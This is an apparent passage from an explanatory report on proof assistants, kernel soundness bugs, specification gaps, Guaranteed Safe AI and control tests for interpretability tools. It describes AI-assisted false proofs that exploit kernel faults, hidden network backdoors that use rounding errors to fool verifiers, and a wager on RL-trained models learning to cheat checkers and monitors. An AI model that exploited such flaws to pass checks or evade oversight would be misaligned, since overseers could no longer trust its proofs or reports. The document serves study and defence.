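    ∃ a b : Nat, 1 < a ∧ 1 < b ∧ a * b = 8051 :=
  ⟨83, 97, by decide⟩
```

The first line names the theorem, the second states that 8051 is the product of two whole numbers greater than 1, and the third supplies those numbers and calls a tactic, `decide`, to prove the arithmetic. If someone replaced 97 with 93, Lean would reject the proof.

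A reader who relies on this theorem still has to trust the kernel, which could contain a bug. The Lean manual describes a tool called comparator that can require several independently written kernels to accept the same proof. The manual recommends comparator for any proof that might be malicious, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed.

The reader also has to trust the axioms, the assumptions that Lean accepts without proof. Lean has three standard axioms, and the command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem uses. If the proof is unfinished, an extra axiom appears in the list.

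A theorem's formal statement and the definitions behind it have to mean what the reader thinks they mean. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a researcher describes directing the agent Claude Code to formalise an old computer-science paper. More than 60 per cent of the resulting Lean code consisted of definitions. Lean can confirm that the theorems follow from the definitions, but somebody has to check that the definitions match the paper.

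Finally, the reader relies on the computer that runs the kernel. If a theorem is about a program, the reader also relies on the compiler, according to ammkrn's guide to Lean's type checker, because a proof about source code doesn't rule out errors introduced when the compiler translates it.

Paulson's *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (2022) compares two ways to keep the trusted part of a proof assistant small. A system meets the de Bruijn criterion if it stores the full low-level proof as a certificate that a sceptic can check with a small program of their own. Lean and Rocq meet this criterion.

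Robin Milner developed the other design, the LCF architecture, in the 1970s because full proofs filled up the memory of the computers he used. An LCF-style system such as Isabelle performs each step of a proof but keeps only the resulting theorem. Its programming language has a special type of value for theorems, and only the axioms and rules of inference can create one. No search program a user writes can produce a theorem without proving it. But since the system produces no certificate, a sceptic has to trust its kernel.

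People used to do most of the searching. Bernstein (2025) reports in *Papers with computer-checked proofs* that it took a few weeks per paper. In Philipp's project, AI agents wrote all the code, specifications and proofs for a set of programs that check other programs' certificates. A person decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, but nobody reviewed the code or the proofs. In the main test, the checkers certified all 3,726 answers from one solver. The project also found wrong "no solution" answers from several solvers.

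### The specification gap

Philipp's reviewer had to check for a specification gap, a difference between the statement that someone formally proved and what people wanted to know. A kernel can't check for this. Suppose someone had left "1 < *a*" and "1 < *b*" out of the theorem about 8051. The kernel would correctly accept 1 and 8051 as a proof, but the theorem would hold for every number, prime or not. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, calls the similar gap between what users want and what programs do the "intent gap", and argues that AI-generated code greatly enlarges it.

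*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sorting program whose specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because nothing in an empty list is out of order. The paper's benchmark contains 182 cases in which a specification in the programming language Dafny doesn't match the English requirement, but the code still passes verification.

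*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes the same kind of mistake in practice. An AI-written routine for the encryption scheme FrodoKEM packed two bits into each coefficient, which was correct for the smallest version of the scheme but wrong for the larger ones. All the proofs succeeded, and only tests with known answers for the larger versions exposed the error.

AI can help people find these gaps. In claimcheck, one model translates the specification into English without seeing the requirement, and a second model compares the translation with the English requirement. On Dafny, the average share of good and bad specifications classified correctly was 93 per cent with this method, compared with 84 per cent when one model saw both documents. The second model's result is useful, but it doesn't carry the assurance of a proof. Someone who accepts it without reading the specification lets a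 model replace their judgment about whether the specification matches the requirement, which the proof can't check.

### Verified bounds on neural networks

Alignment researchers can use these methods only for claims they can state precisely. The easiest claims to state this way are about a network's inputs and outputs. For example, a developer might want to prove that a network will still recognise a stop sign if every pixel changes by up to 1 per cent.

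There are far too many such images to test, so a verifier can start with the range of each pixel and calculate, layer by layer, the range in which each neuron's output must lie. If the lowest possible score for "stop sign" is above the highest possible score for any other label, the claim holds for every image within those pixel ranges.

The ranges are safe but often too wide. Suppose two neurons both copy an input that lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and a third subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always 0, but a verifier that treats the copies as independent will calculate a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors can grow from layer to layer until the final range is useless. Verifiers can track more of how neurons' values depend on each other, but this takes more computation.

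*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by the maintainer of the software-testing library Hypothesis, argues that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools. It adds that proofs often treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact, so their conclusions may not apply to the real network.

One way to reduce the effort is to train a network to supply the certificate. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, May 2026), a research plan from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), discusses this for systems such as a neural network that controls a power grid. Engineers can show that a system is stable by finding a Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves like energy and keeps falling until the system settles. Finding one can be very hard, but checking it is much easier. A neural certificate is a learned version of such a function, so AI does the search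 and a small trusted checker verifies the result.

These methods suit claims about stability better than claims about honesty. A proof of stability can cover a range of pixel values, which is easy to define, but a proof that a language model never deceives its users would have to cover every conversation and would need a formal definition of deception.

### Compact proofs from interpretability

Researchers could also prove more about a network by first working out how it operates. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this on 151 networks trained to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network was a one-layer transformer, a small version of the design behind most language models.

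Researchers examined the weights and found that each network pays more attention to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. The number 40, for example, gets about 3.4 times as much attention as 39. They used this explanation to construct proofs that a network's accuracy is at least some figure *b*.

The simplest proof doesn't use the explanation and runs the network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. A shorter one uses the network's structure to test only inputs with at most three different numbers. Instead of testing 5, 9, 40, 12, it tests simpler inputs such as 5, 5, 40, 12 and 9, 9, 40, 12. If the network gets all the relevant simpler inputs right, it must also get the original right. The shortest proofs use the whole explanation and replace parts of the network with simple approximations.

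| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Average accuracy proved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test every input | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Test inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |

The networks' true accuracy was 99.9 per cent, so the last proof is valid but leaves much of their performance unexplained. Its bound falls short partly because the proof assumes that whatever the explanation leaves out behaves in the worst possible way. A poor explanation therefore gives a low bound, but the bound is still valid.

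This gives compact proofs an advantage over the natural language autoencoders described earlier, whose false descriptions can sound as plausible as true ones. With a compact proof, a researcher can take an explanation from an untrusted AI system and check how much it proves. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents the method as a way to assess causal explanations of networks regardless of how researchers obtained them.

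The worst-case assumption is also the main obstacle to using the method on larger models. Gross and colleagues replaced several matrices in the network with simple approximations. The errors were small and in practice added up to little. But the proof had to assume they combined in the worst possible way, which made the total error orders of magnitude larger and the resulting bound useless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up. They suggest estimating typical behaviour instead, which would give up some of the certainty of a proof.

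Even a much better version would need something to measure. "Picks the largest number" is easy to formalise, and "is not scheming" isn't.

### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

The most ambitious proposal would extend proofs from networks to their effects on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls for systems with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier, which can treat the AI itself as a black box, then supplies a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it fails to.

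The argument for the approach is that tests can miss serious failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A model might also recognise a test and behave well only during it.

Critics doubt that anyone can write the world model. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* compares the proposal with the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers verified that the program was free of certain internal faults but proved nothing about the landing itself. By one estimate, software accounts for only about 20 per cent of the risk of failure in Mars missions. Biology is even harder to model. Scientists might have to simulate some 36 trillion cells for years to predict exactly how a new virus would affect a person. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes.

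A comment published with *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* replies that many proposals are narrower than this. For example, proving that a DNA synthesiser can't make certain known pathogens doesn't require a model of the human body. The reply is fair for those pathogens, but it doesn't cover new ones.

Dalrymple and colleagues respond that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model's chance of being wrong at each step is at most *ε*, a proof covering *n* steps should hold in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. This guarantee accounts for the model's possible errors, but it may be weak. With a 0.1 per cent chance of error per step, the lower bound falls to about 37 per cent after 1,000 steps.

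Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans would need an accurate picture of the world, so accurate world models must be possible. But people would have to understand such a model to check it, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both highly accurate and interpretable. They suggest that the verifier could check actions against a set of things people might do, without predicting which they will choose. However, the verifier can prove fewer actions safe as the set grows.

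Their last reply is that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* thinks this only moves the problem, and wants researchers to examine the specific threats directly instead.

The safety specification may be even harder to write. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who receives it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. The rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but the verifier would then need a reliable way to read beliefs from a neural network. The proposal treats the AI as a black box precisely to avoid this interpretability problem.

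ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple originally led, has since changed course. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general-purpose models were improving so fast that the programme no longer needed to train specialised ones. The programme moved £18 million into tools for modelling and proof. The 2026 plan also gives less weight to the programme's original hope that countries would agree to deploy powerful AI only behind a verified "gatekeeper", because that had become less likely.

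Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people will mainly need to trust the specifications and assumptions. The programme is therefore funding tools that show people edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. It has begun with cybersecurity, where engineers can often state exactly what a program must never do. Dalrymple has suggested a formally verified firewall as an early demonstration.

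## When a machine-checked proof does not show what it seems to

In documented cases from 2025 and 2026, proof assistants accepted false proofs because of kernel faults or an extra axiom, and accepted correct proofs of the wrong statement. AI models helped find many of the faults.

### Why one false proof is enough

A soundness bug is a fault in a kernel that lets someone prove a false statement. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) describes such bugs as rare and explains that anyone who can exploit one can get the kernel to certify False, which has no valid proof. Every other statement can then be proved from False.

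If a kernel accepted 0 = 1, it would be possible to prove that all numbers are equal, because multiplying both sides by *a* − *b*, the difference between any two numbers, gives 0 = *a* − *b*. Contradictions outside arithmetic also make false statements provable. If a kernel has accepted both a statement *P* and its negation, then "*P*, or this program is safe" follows from *P*, and combining that with the negation of *P* proves that the program is safe. The same steps can prove that the program is unsafe.

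A proof written in good faith is very unlikely to trigger such a fault. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes three that needed a deliberately constructed input, and notes that they matter for proofs from an untrusted source. But certificates were supposed to make it safe to accept proofs from such sources.

In March 2026 a researcher named Stérin had Claude Opus 4.6 search several kernels for proofs of False, with tips from experts. The model found seven in Rocq, two in nanoda (a Lean kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust) and one in lean4lean (a Lean kernel written in Lean itself), but none in Lean's official kernel.

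The official kernel's clean result turned out to be weak evidence. Between 22 July and 21 August, Lean's developers released fixes for eight faults that could have let a false proof through, and AI models had helped find at least five of them. At least one of the eight was already there in March. Claude had missed the fault behind that summer's best-known false proof. Brossard (2026), in the security advisory *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, lists every version of Lean 4 up to 4.31.0 as affected by it.

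Patrick Hulin found the earliest of the eight with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. For one kind of definition, the kernel had not checked whether the body contained variables to which the definition gave no meaning. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), which announced the fix on 22 July, only a hostile metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel could exploit this. A metaprogram is code that runs while Lean processes a file, usually to construct proofs. A hostile one could already cheat in more direct ways, so the fault gave attackers little that was new. It did not affect people who used Comparator, the tool that Lean's manual recommends for proofs that might be dishonest.

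### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The next fault was more serious and involved the Collatz conjecture, which nobody had proved or disproved. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" produced with AI assistance. Lean's kernel and Nanoda both accepted it. Lean's list of the axioms used in the disproof was empty, so it did not seem to rest on any hidden assumption.

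*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura, traces the bug to how the kernel handles inductive types, which are data types defined by the ways their values can be built. A list, for example, is either empty or an item followed by another list. When one inductive type is nested inside another, the kernel generates an auxiliary type to reason about the combination. If the inner type had a parameter that none of its values used, that parameter disappeared from the auxiliary type. The kernel then never checked the parameter, so it could contain a malformed expression. The part of Lean that processes ordinary source code would have caught the error, but Kumar's proof bypassed that part by sending the definition straight to the kernel.

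Nanoda did inspect the malformed expression that Lean's kernel skipped, but the version that accepted the proof was a week old and had a different fault. When an expression extracted a field from a piece of data, that version did not check which type the field belonged to, so it accepted the malformed expression.

Kiran Gopinathan worked out the cause on 28 July, reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) dates the patched release to the same day. But in an advisory on 2 August, Brossard still told users that no stable release contained the fix.

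Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda fault, and Kumar could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report, though he believed the timing was a coincidence. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the Lean fix, suggested that both faults were found around the same time because models strong enough to find them had just become available. Brossard quotes de Moura as saying, "This is going to keep happening."

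Anyone who reviewed the disproof could see that it was a cheat, and so could Claude. The danger is greater when nobody reviews the proof, as when a company's software automatically accepts a safety proof because two kernels have passed it.

### How independent the checkers are

Two kernels with unrelated faults would rarely accept the same bad proof by accident. But someone who wants a bad proof to pass can look for one that exploits faults in both.

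De Moura still concludes that independent checking works, since the Collatz proof depended on two separate faults and an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it. That is true of this case, but three other faults, which Lean's developers fixed in August, complicate his conclusion. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found them using the company's internal models. *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), in the Lean Language Reference, lists which other kernels they affected.

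| Fault in the official kernel | What was missing | Other kernels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nested types (the Collatz proof) | A check on parameters that no value uses | Nanoda made the check, but an old version had another fault; lean4lean had the same fault |
| Equality cache | A guarantee that comparing two expressions gives the same answer whatever came before | Nanoda rejected both known exploits |
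| Test for propositions | An error message when the kernel could not tell whether something was a proposition | Nanoda accepted the false proof; Lean's developers believe lean4lean would not |
| Memory counter | Protection against overflow | Kernels that do not use Lean's runtime, such as nanoda, were unaffected |

A kernel may confirm that *A* equals *B* and that *B* equals *C*, yet fail to confirm that *A* equals *C*. Lean's equality cache supplied the third result, but only if the kernel had already made the other two comparisons, so the same comparison could succeed at one time and fail at another. The supplied result was correct, but a crafted input could use the inconsistency to derive False.

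The fault in the test for propositions bears most on whether the checkers are independent. When the test could not settle a case, it returned "no" instead of rejecting the input, which switched off a later safeguard. Nanoda has a different author and is written in a different programming language, but it accepted the same false proof. Using the official kernel with nanoda would therefore not have caught this fault, and using it with lean4lean would not have caught the Collatz fault. A user with current versions of all three would probably have rejected both false proofs.

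Lean4lean shared the Collatz fault because its developers had ported that part of the code from the official kernel. It is also a Lean program, so it depends on the runtime in which the memory counter could overflow. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version of Lean's kernel is unlikely to be present in another. This holds best for slips that only one programmer makes, and less well for copied code or a tricky point in the logic that two people may misjudge in the same way.

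### False proofs that do not break the kernel's logic

A kernel can apply every rule correctly and still accept an invalid proof if it receives corrupted data from another program. *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, January 2026) used a malformed number to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. The kernel's fast arithmetic treated the malformed number as neither greater than a certain value nor less than or equal to it. This is a contradiction, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction, including the theorem.

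The proof passed lean4checker and SafeVerify, two tools for rechecking Lean proofs. Both load Lean's compiled files directly into memory, so the malformed number stayed malformed. A third tool, Comparator, writes the proof out as text and reads it back in. This turned the number into an ordinary 4,294,967,296, so the proof failed. SafeVerify's maintainer published a fix about five and a half hours after Hanson's message.

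Another false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem appeared in September. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes how the security company found the underlying fault in Lean while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Lean has a function that extracts part of a string. For an extremely distant position in the string, the function's logical definition returned an empty string, but its compiled version returned the whole string. A proof that used both could conclude that an empty string was not empty.

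Lean's developers had a fix for the memory problem within about 90 minutes of the report and merged it within about three hours. Five days later, they removed the remaining disagreement between the definition and the compiled code. The kernel was not at fault. To use the compiled result, the proof had to call the `native_decide` tactic, which adds an axiom that the compiled code is correct.

That axiom revealed the problem with the proof. Most Lean proofs use only Lean's three standard axioms, and the command `#print axioms` showed a fourth. The command is a good way to detect assumptions that an author has slipped in, including an axiom that simply asserts the theorem. It did not reveal the problem with the Collatz disproof, for which it listed no axioms, or with Hanson's proof, for which it listed only a standard one.

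### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

A proof can pass every kernel's check and still prove the wrong statement. One cause is that some symbols mean something different in Lean than on paper. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that an AI agent never overspends, and writes that the budget minus the spending is always at least 0. If both are natural numbers, this theorem has a valid one-line proof even for an agent that spends ten times its budget.

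A mistake in the original question can have the same effect. In November 2025, Boris Alexeev gave Harmonic's AI system, Aristotle, a formal version of problem 124 from a collection of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Aristotle produced a Lean proof within hours. Terence Tao then pointed out that Erdős had stated the problem in three papers and left out a key condition in two of them. Without that condition, the problem followed from a known result. Aristotle had correctly proved the easier version, and the proof drew attention to an omission that people had overlooked for decades.

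The most prominent case concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems is to determine whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite at some point. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an internal AI system's proof that a smooth flow can blow up, both as a written paper and in Lean.

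The official Clay problem, which Charles Fefferman set out in 2000, includes an option in which an external force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's system proved that version. But *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (Howlett, 2026) reports that most specialists had been thinking of a fluid with no such force, and wanted to know whether its own motion could make it blow up. Within eleven days of the announcement, three other mathematicians had proved that OpenAI's method cannot settle that question, because the blow-up disappears when the force is removed. Luis Silvestre, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, considers the Clay problem settled and the main problem still open.

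This is a specification gap, though it would be unfair to call it a formalisation error, since the official wording allowed the force. The gap arose even though an expert had written the statement and other experts had studied it for a quarter of a century, a level of attention that software specifications rarely get.

The Lean proof also differs from the paper. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compares the two and finds that the Lean code often imposes stronger conditions on the derivatives of functions than the corresponding results in the paper. Suppose a paper states a lemma for all positive numbers, while the Lean version covers only numbers above 10. If the rest of the Lean proof never needs a smaller number, the final theorem is still proved. But Lean has not checked the paper's lemma, which could be false for 5.

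The theorem can therefore be right even if the paper contains mistakes. In an interview for Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, de Moura said that the Lean proof runs to hundreds of thousands of lines and that members of the community had checked it with verifiers they built. This is strong evidence for the theorem but much weaker evidence for the paper, which a mathematician would read to find out why the theorem holds.

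### Neural networks that differ from their mathematical description

Verifiers for neural networks have had a similar problem. Real networks run on floating-point numbers, which have limited precision, and the verifiers' proofs often ignore the resulting rounding.

In the common 32-bit floating-point format, a computer cannot represent 16,777,217. If it adds 1 to 16,777,216, it gets 16,777,216 again, and if it then subtracts 16,777,216, it gets 0. If it subtracts first and then adds 1, it gets 1, which is the answer both orders give in exact arithmetic. A neural network makes millions of such additions, and their order can depend on the software and the chip.

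Floating-point errors are usually tiny, but they can make a verifier wrong about any input close to the boundary between two answers. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard exploited this in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021). They took networks that a "complete" verifier, which is designed to give a definite answer in every case, had certified as robust around particular images. They then searched near the boundary and found altered images within the certified range that the real networks misclassified. They also built networks that caused a less exact kind of verifier to give wrong results.

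Dániel Zombori and colleagues went further in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), showing that someone could hide a backdoor in a network and use rounding errors to keep the verifier from detecting it. The backdoor let a chosen pattern in the image change the network's answer. A very small random change to the network's weights disabled this attack, but Zombori and colleagues expected other numerical attacks to get around that defence. They argued that a verifier has to account for every detail of the computation the network actually performs.

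A verifier can allow for rounding by widening its ranges, which makes the proofs sound but the bounds weaker. It also has to take into account how the network will run. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) makes the general point that a proof of a program's safety is about a model of how the program executes. Pure mathematics does not have this gap between model and execution, because a theorem about numbers is not a claim about a running program.

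### Defences and what they leave open

Henrik Böving wrote Comparator to handle hostile proofs by keeping the reasoning and discarding the code that produced it. A person supplies a trusted file containing the statement. Comparator runs the untrusted solution in a sandbox with restricted access to the computer, exports the resulting proof as plain text, and checks that it proves the trusted statement. A kernel then examines the proof. Böving described everyday Lean as a fast version that assumes well-meaning users, and he intended Comparator to be impossible to trick without finding a bug in the kernel.

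Kernel bugs have since got past Comparator. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists five definite soundness faults, of which three could not affect Comparator's users. The other two, including the Collatz fault, survived the export and could make Comparator accept an invalid proof unless the user also ran an external kernel such as nanoda. Comparator also can't detect a mistake in the trusted statement, because it takes that statement as given.

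Another approach is to build less into the kernel. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a response to the Collatz disproof, points out that people have found soundness bugs in many proof assistants, including Isabelle. But Isabelle's main logic keeps inductive types out of the kernel. Separate software constructs them from simpler ideas, and the kernel checks the construction, so a mistake there normally leads to a failed proof rather than a false theorem. Breitner's lean-inductive-models takes a step in this direction for Lean by translating inductive types into simpler forms. It caught both exploits of the equality cache. Lean's official kernel now also checks the reasoning rules it generates for each inductive type, which it used to install unchecked.

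Some researchers want to prove that the checker is correct. Candle, which Kumar helped create, is a version of the proof assistant HOL Light with a machine-checked proof that its compiled code accepts only valid theorems. It would not have accepted a proof of False through a programming slip like those in Lean, but it uses a different logic, so it cannot check Lean proofs directly. In the corresponding project for Lean, Lean4lean, developers led by Mario Carneiro are proving in Lean that their checker follows Lean's rules. They have yet to formalise some of the treatment of inductive types, where the Collatz fault lay.

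Even with a finished proof of this kind, people must still trust the software that checked the checker, the hardware, and the consistency of the logic. A logic is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent logic strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. A stronger logic might prove it, but people would then have to trust the stronger logic.

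For many safety claims, the logic only needs to be consistent for a proof to show that the claim is true of the program as modeled. *Safety Is Π₁* considers claims that a program will never do some forbidden thing. Suppose that a logic proved such a claim but the program broke the rule at step 500. The logic could also prove that the program broke the rule, by tracing those 500 steps. It would then prove both the claim and its opposite, so it would be inconsistent.

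Even with these defences, a person still has to read the statement, which is easiest when it is short and uses familiar definitions. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 with Claude's help, in about 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times reports that the organisation that develops Lean ran the proof through its checker and had "full confidence" in it. Nobody can read 17 million lines, but a mathematician can read the statement in a minute: apart from certain known exceptions, every zero of the zeta function has real part ½. The mathematician must also check how the proof defines the zeta function. A specification for a power grid or an operating system might include thousands of lines of definitions that few people would have reason to know well.

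### A bet on the next false proof

In September 2026 two specialists in formal methods bet $256 on whether a flawed proof will fool experts. The one who expects it to has a background in cybersecurity, and the other writes and reviews Lean metaprograms. The security specialist wins if, within a year, someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers examine and discuss it, and nobody discovers the flaw for at least 48 hours. The flaw could be either a kernel exploit or a subtly wrong statement.

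The security specialist's argument is based on how AI companies train their models. Lean is attractive for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and a score reinforces what worked, because its kernel can check any number of proofs automatically. But a model that exploits a flaw in the kernel gets the same score as one that finds a proof, and models trained this way have repeatedly learned to cheat on other tasks. The specialist also expects exploits in places nobody thought to defend, citing Rowhammer, an attack that alters data in a memory chip by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells. A model that had learned to beat both the kernel and a company's monitoring systems could probably also deceive many people.

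The Lean programmer agrees that models will cheat and that more soundness bugs will turn up, but doubts that an exploit could stay hidden from experts looking for it. Exploits tend to be brittle. For example, Lean immediately rejects the malformed definition from the Collatz disproof when someone writes it out as ordinary source code. An expert can run many such tests on a suspicious proof safely, because the text Comparator exports contains no code to run. Most cheating also requires unusual commands, which reviewers can search for.

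The Collatz case partly supports the programmer, since reviewers recognised the cheating when they looked. But this cheating was easy to suspect, because Kumar's result would have astonished mathematicians. A false proof of something they already believed would attract less scrutiny. The programmer worries most about an exploit buried in an enormous proof, perhaps 100 million lines long, and concedes that the argument barely applies to misformalised statements. Tests for malformed definitions would miss such statements, because nothing in them is malformed.

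## Control tests of interpretability methods

A proof is either valid or not, so everyone can agree that a proof-checking kernel has made an error when it accepts an invalid one. Errors in interpretability tools are harder to detect because nobody knows the correct description of what a large network computes. But researchers can test a tool on a network for which they know some answers are wrong. For example, a network with random weights has learned nothing, so a tool is wrong if it identifies a learned concept of sarcasm there.

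Running an interpretability tool on a random network is a control test, much like giving some patients in a drug trial a placebo. If the tool produces explanations for a random network as readily as for a trained one, its success is not evidence that the explanations describe anything the trained network learned. Some of them could still be true, but they may instead describe the text researchers fed in or the network's basic design.

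### How the methods work

Feature attribution scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. For an image, the result is often a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that contributed most. A simple version measures, for each pixel, how much the network's score for "dog" would change if that pixel became slightly brighter.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations. To find out whether a network represents sentiment, they might record its activations on a thousand film reviews, train the probe to tell positive reviews from negative ones, and test it on new reviews. A high score shows that the activations contain information about sentiment but not that the network uses it, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out.

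Sparse autoencoders try to break an activation into meaningful parts. Many researchers think that networks represent more concepts than an activation has numbers, by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap. A sparse autoencoder turns an activation *x* into a much longer list of feature strengths *h*, most of them zero, then adds up the corresponding directions to get a reconstruction *x̂*. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, give the standard loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

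‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*‖*h*‖₁, where *h* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ) and *x̂* = *W*ₐ*h* + *b*ₐ

*W*ₑ and *b*ₑ are the weights of the encoder, which computes how strongly each feature is active, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. *W*ₐ and *b*ₐ belong to the decoder, which holds the directions.

The reconstruction error ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² penalises lost information. The sparsity penalty *λ*‖*h*‖₁ adds up the strengths of all the features and multiplies the sum by a constant, which pushes the autoencoder to use only a few. If *λ* is 0.1, a perfect reconstruction from 50 features of strength 1 has a loss of 5, while one with an error of 2 from five such features has a loss of 2.5, so training favours the less accurate but simpler reconstruction. The loss doesn't measure whether people can understand the features. Researchers hope that the simplest descriptions will use the network's own concepts.

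An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, so researchers usually use a language model to label them. The model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes a short description. A second model sees only the description and predicts which new passages will activate the feature. The automated interpretability score is the share of these predictions that are correct, so if half the passages activate the feature, guessing scores 0.5. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* repeats a warning from the OpenAI researchers who developed this kind of scoring: the score doesn't distinguish a label that captures what a feature does from one that captures something correlated with it. If a feature responds to the word "goal" and most of the test passages are about sport, the label "football" may score well.

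Activation patching tests whether an activation affects a model's answer. A researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and on "The Colosseum is in", then copies one activation from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome", the copied activation affects the answer.

Attribution graphs are more ambitious, because they try to show the steps by which a model reached an output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) trains a "cross-layer transcoder" to imitate the multilayer perceptrons, the blocks of neurons found in most layers of a language model. Like a sparse autoencoder, the transcoder has sparsely active features and is trained to minimize a reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty, but it predicts the blocks' outputs from their inputs. Substituting it for the original blocks gives a replacement model. On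 prompts that excluded the easiest predictions, the best replacement for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original half the time.

To study a single prompt, researchers correct the replacement by adding back whatever the transcoder missed at each layer. They also freeze the model's attention, which determines how information moves between words. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that the resulting local replacement model behaves exactly like the original, but only on that prompt. The graph shows how much each active feature adds to later features and to the output. In one example, the model has to finish the acronym for the fictional "National Digital Analytics Group" after the letter N. The graph has three main paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features for their first letters to the output "DAG".

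Even a random transcoder would match exactly once the missing part was added back, so the exact match is no evidence that the graph is right. Ameisen and colleagues therefore alter features and check whether the rest of the model responds as the graph predicts. They report that it generally does, with some deviations. The graphs don't show why the model attended to one word rather than another, because the method takes attention as given.

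### Saliency maps and patching illusions

Control tests became prominent in interpretability in 2018, when Julius Adebayo and colleagues applied them to saliency maps. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes their two checks: replacing a network's weights with random values, and training a network on images with shuffled labels. Either change should substantially alter a map that depends on what the network learned. Two well-known methods, guided backpropagation and deconvolution, failed the check with random weights. A simple edge-detection program could also draw a convincing map that traces the outline of a dog.

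A method can pass both checks and still be useless. For example, a map that gave each pixel an arbitrary number calculated from the weights would pass, because it would change whenever the weights did. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) tests its own attribution methods by randomising weights, but notes that randomising a network from its top layers down has shortcomings as a test. Saliency maps can also be manipulated, which randomising weights doesn't reveal. In 2019 other researchers found small changes to an image that altered the map however they liked but left the network's output almost the same.

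Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 that patching can mislead when researchers patch only part of an activation, even though the method looks safer because it changes the network and observes the result. Suppose an activation contains two numbers, *u* and *v*. The first is 1 when the prompt is about Paris and −1 when it is about Rome, but it has no effect on later parts of the network. Changing *v* would change the answer, but *v* is 0 for both prompts. A researcher who copies the sum *u* + *v* from the Paris run into the Rome run, and leaves the difference *u* − *v* alone, changes (*u*, *v*) from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The answer changes because *v* is now 1, a value it had in neither run. The researcher might conclude that the network stores the city in this sum, when the patch actually switched on a pathway that the network wasn't using.

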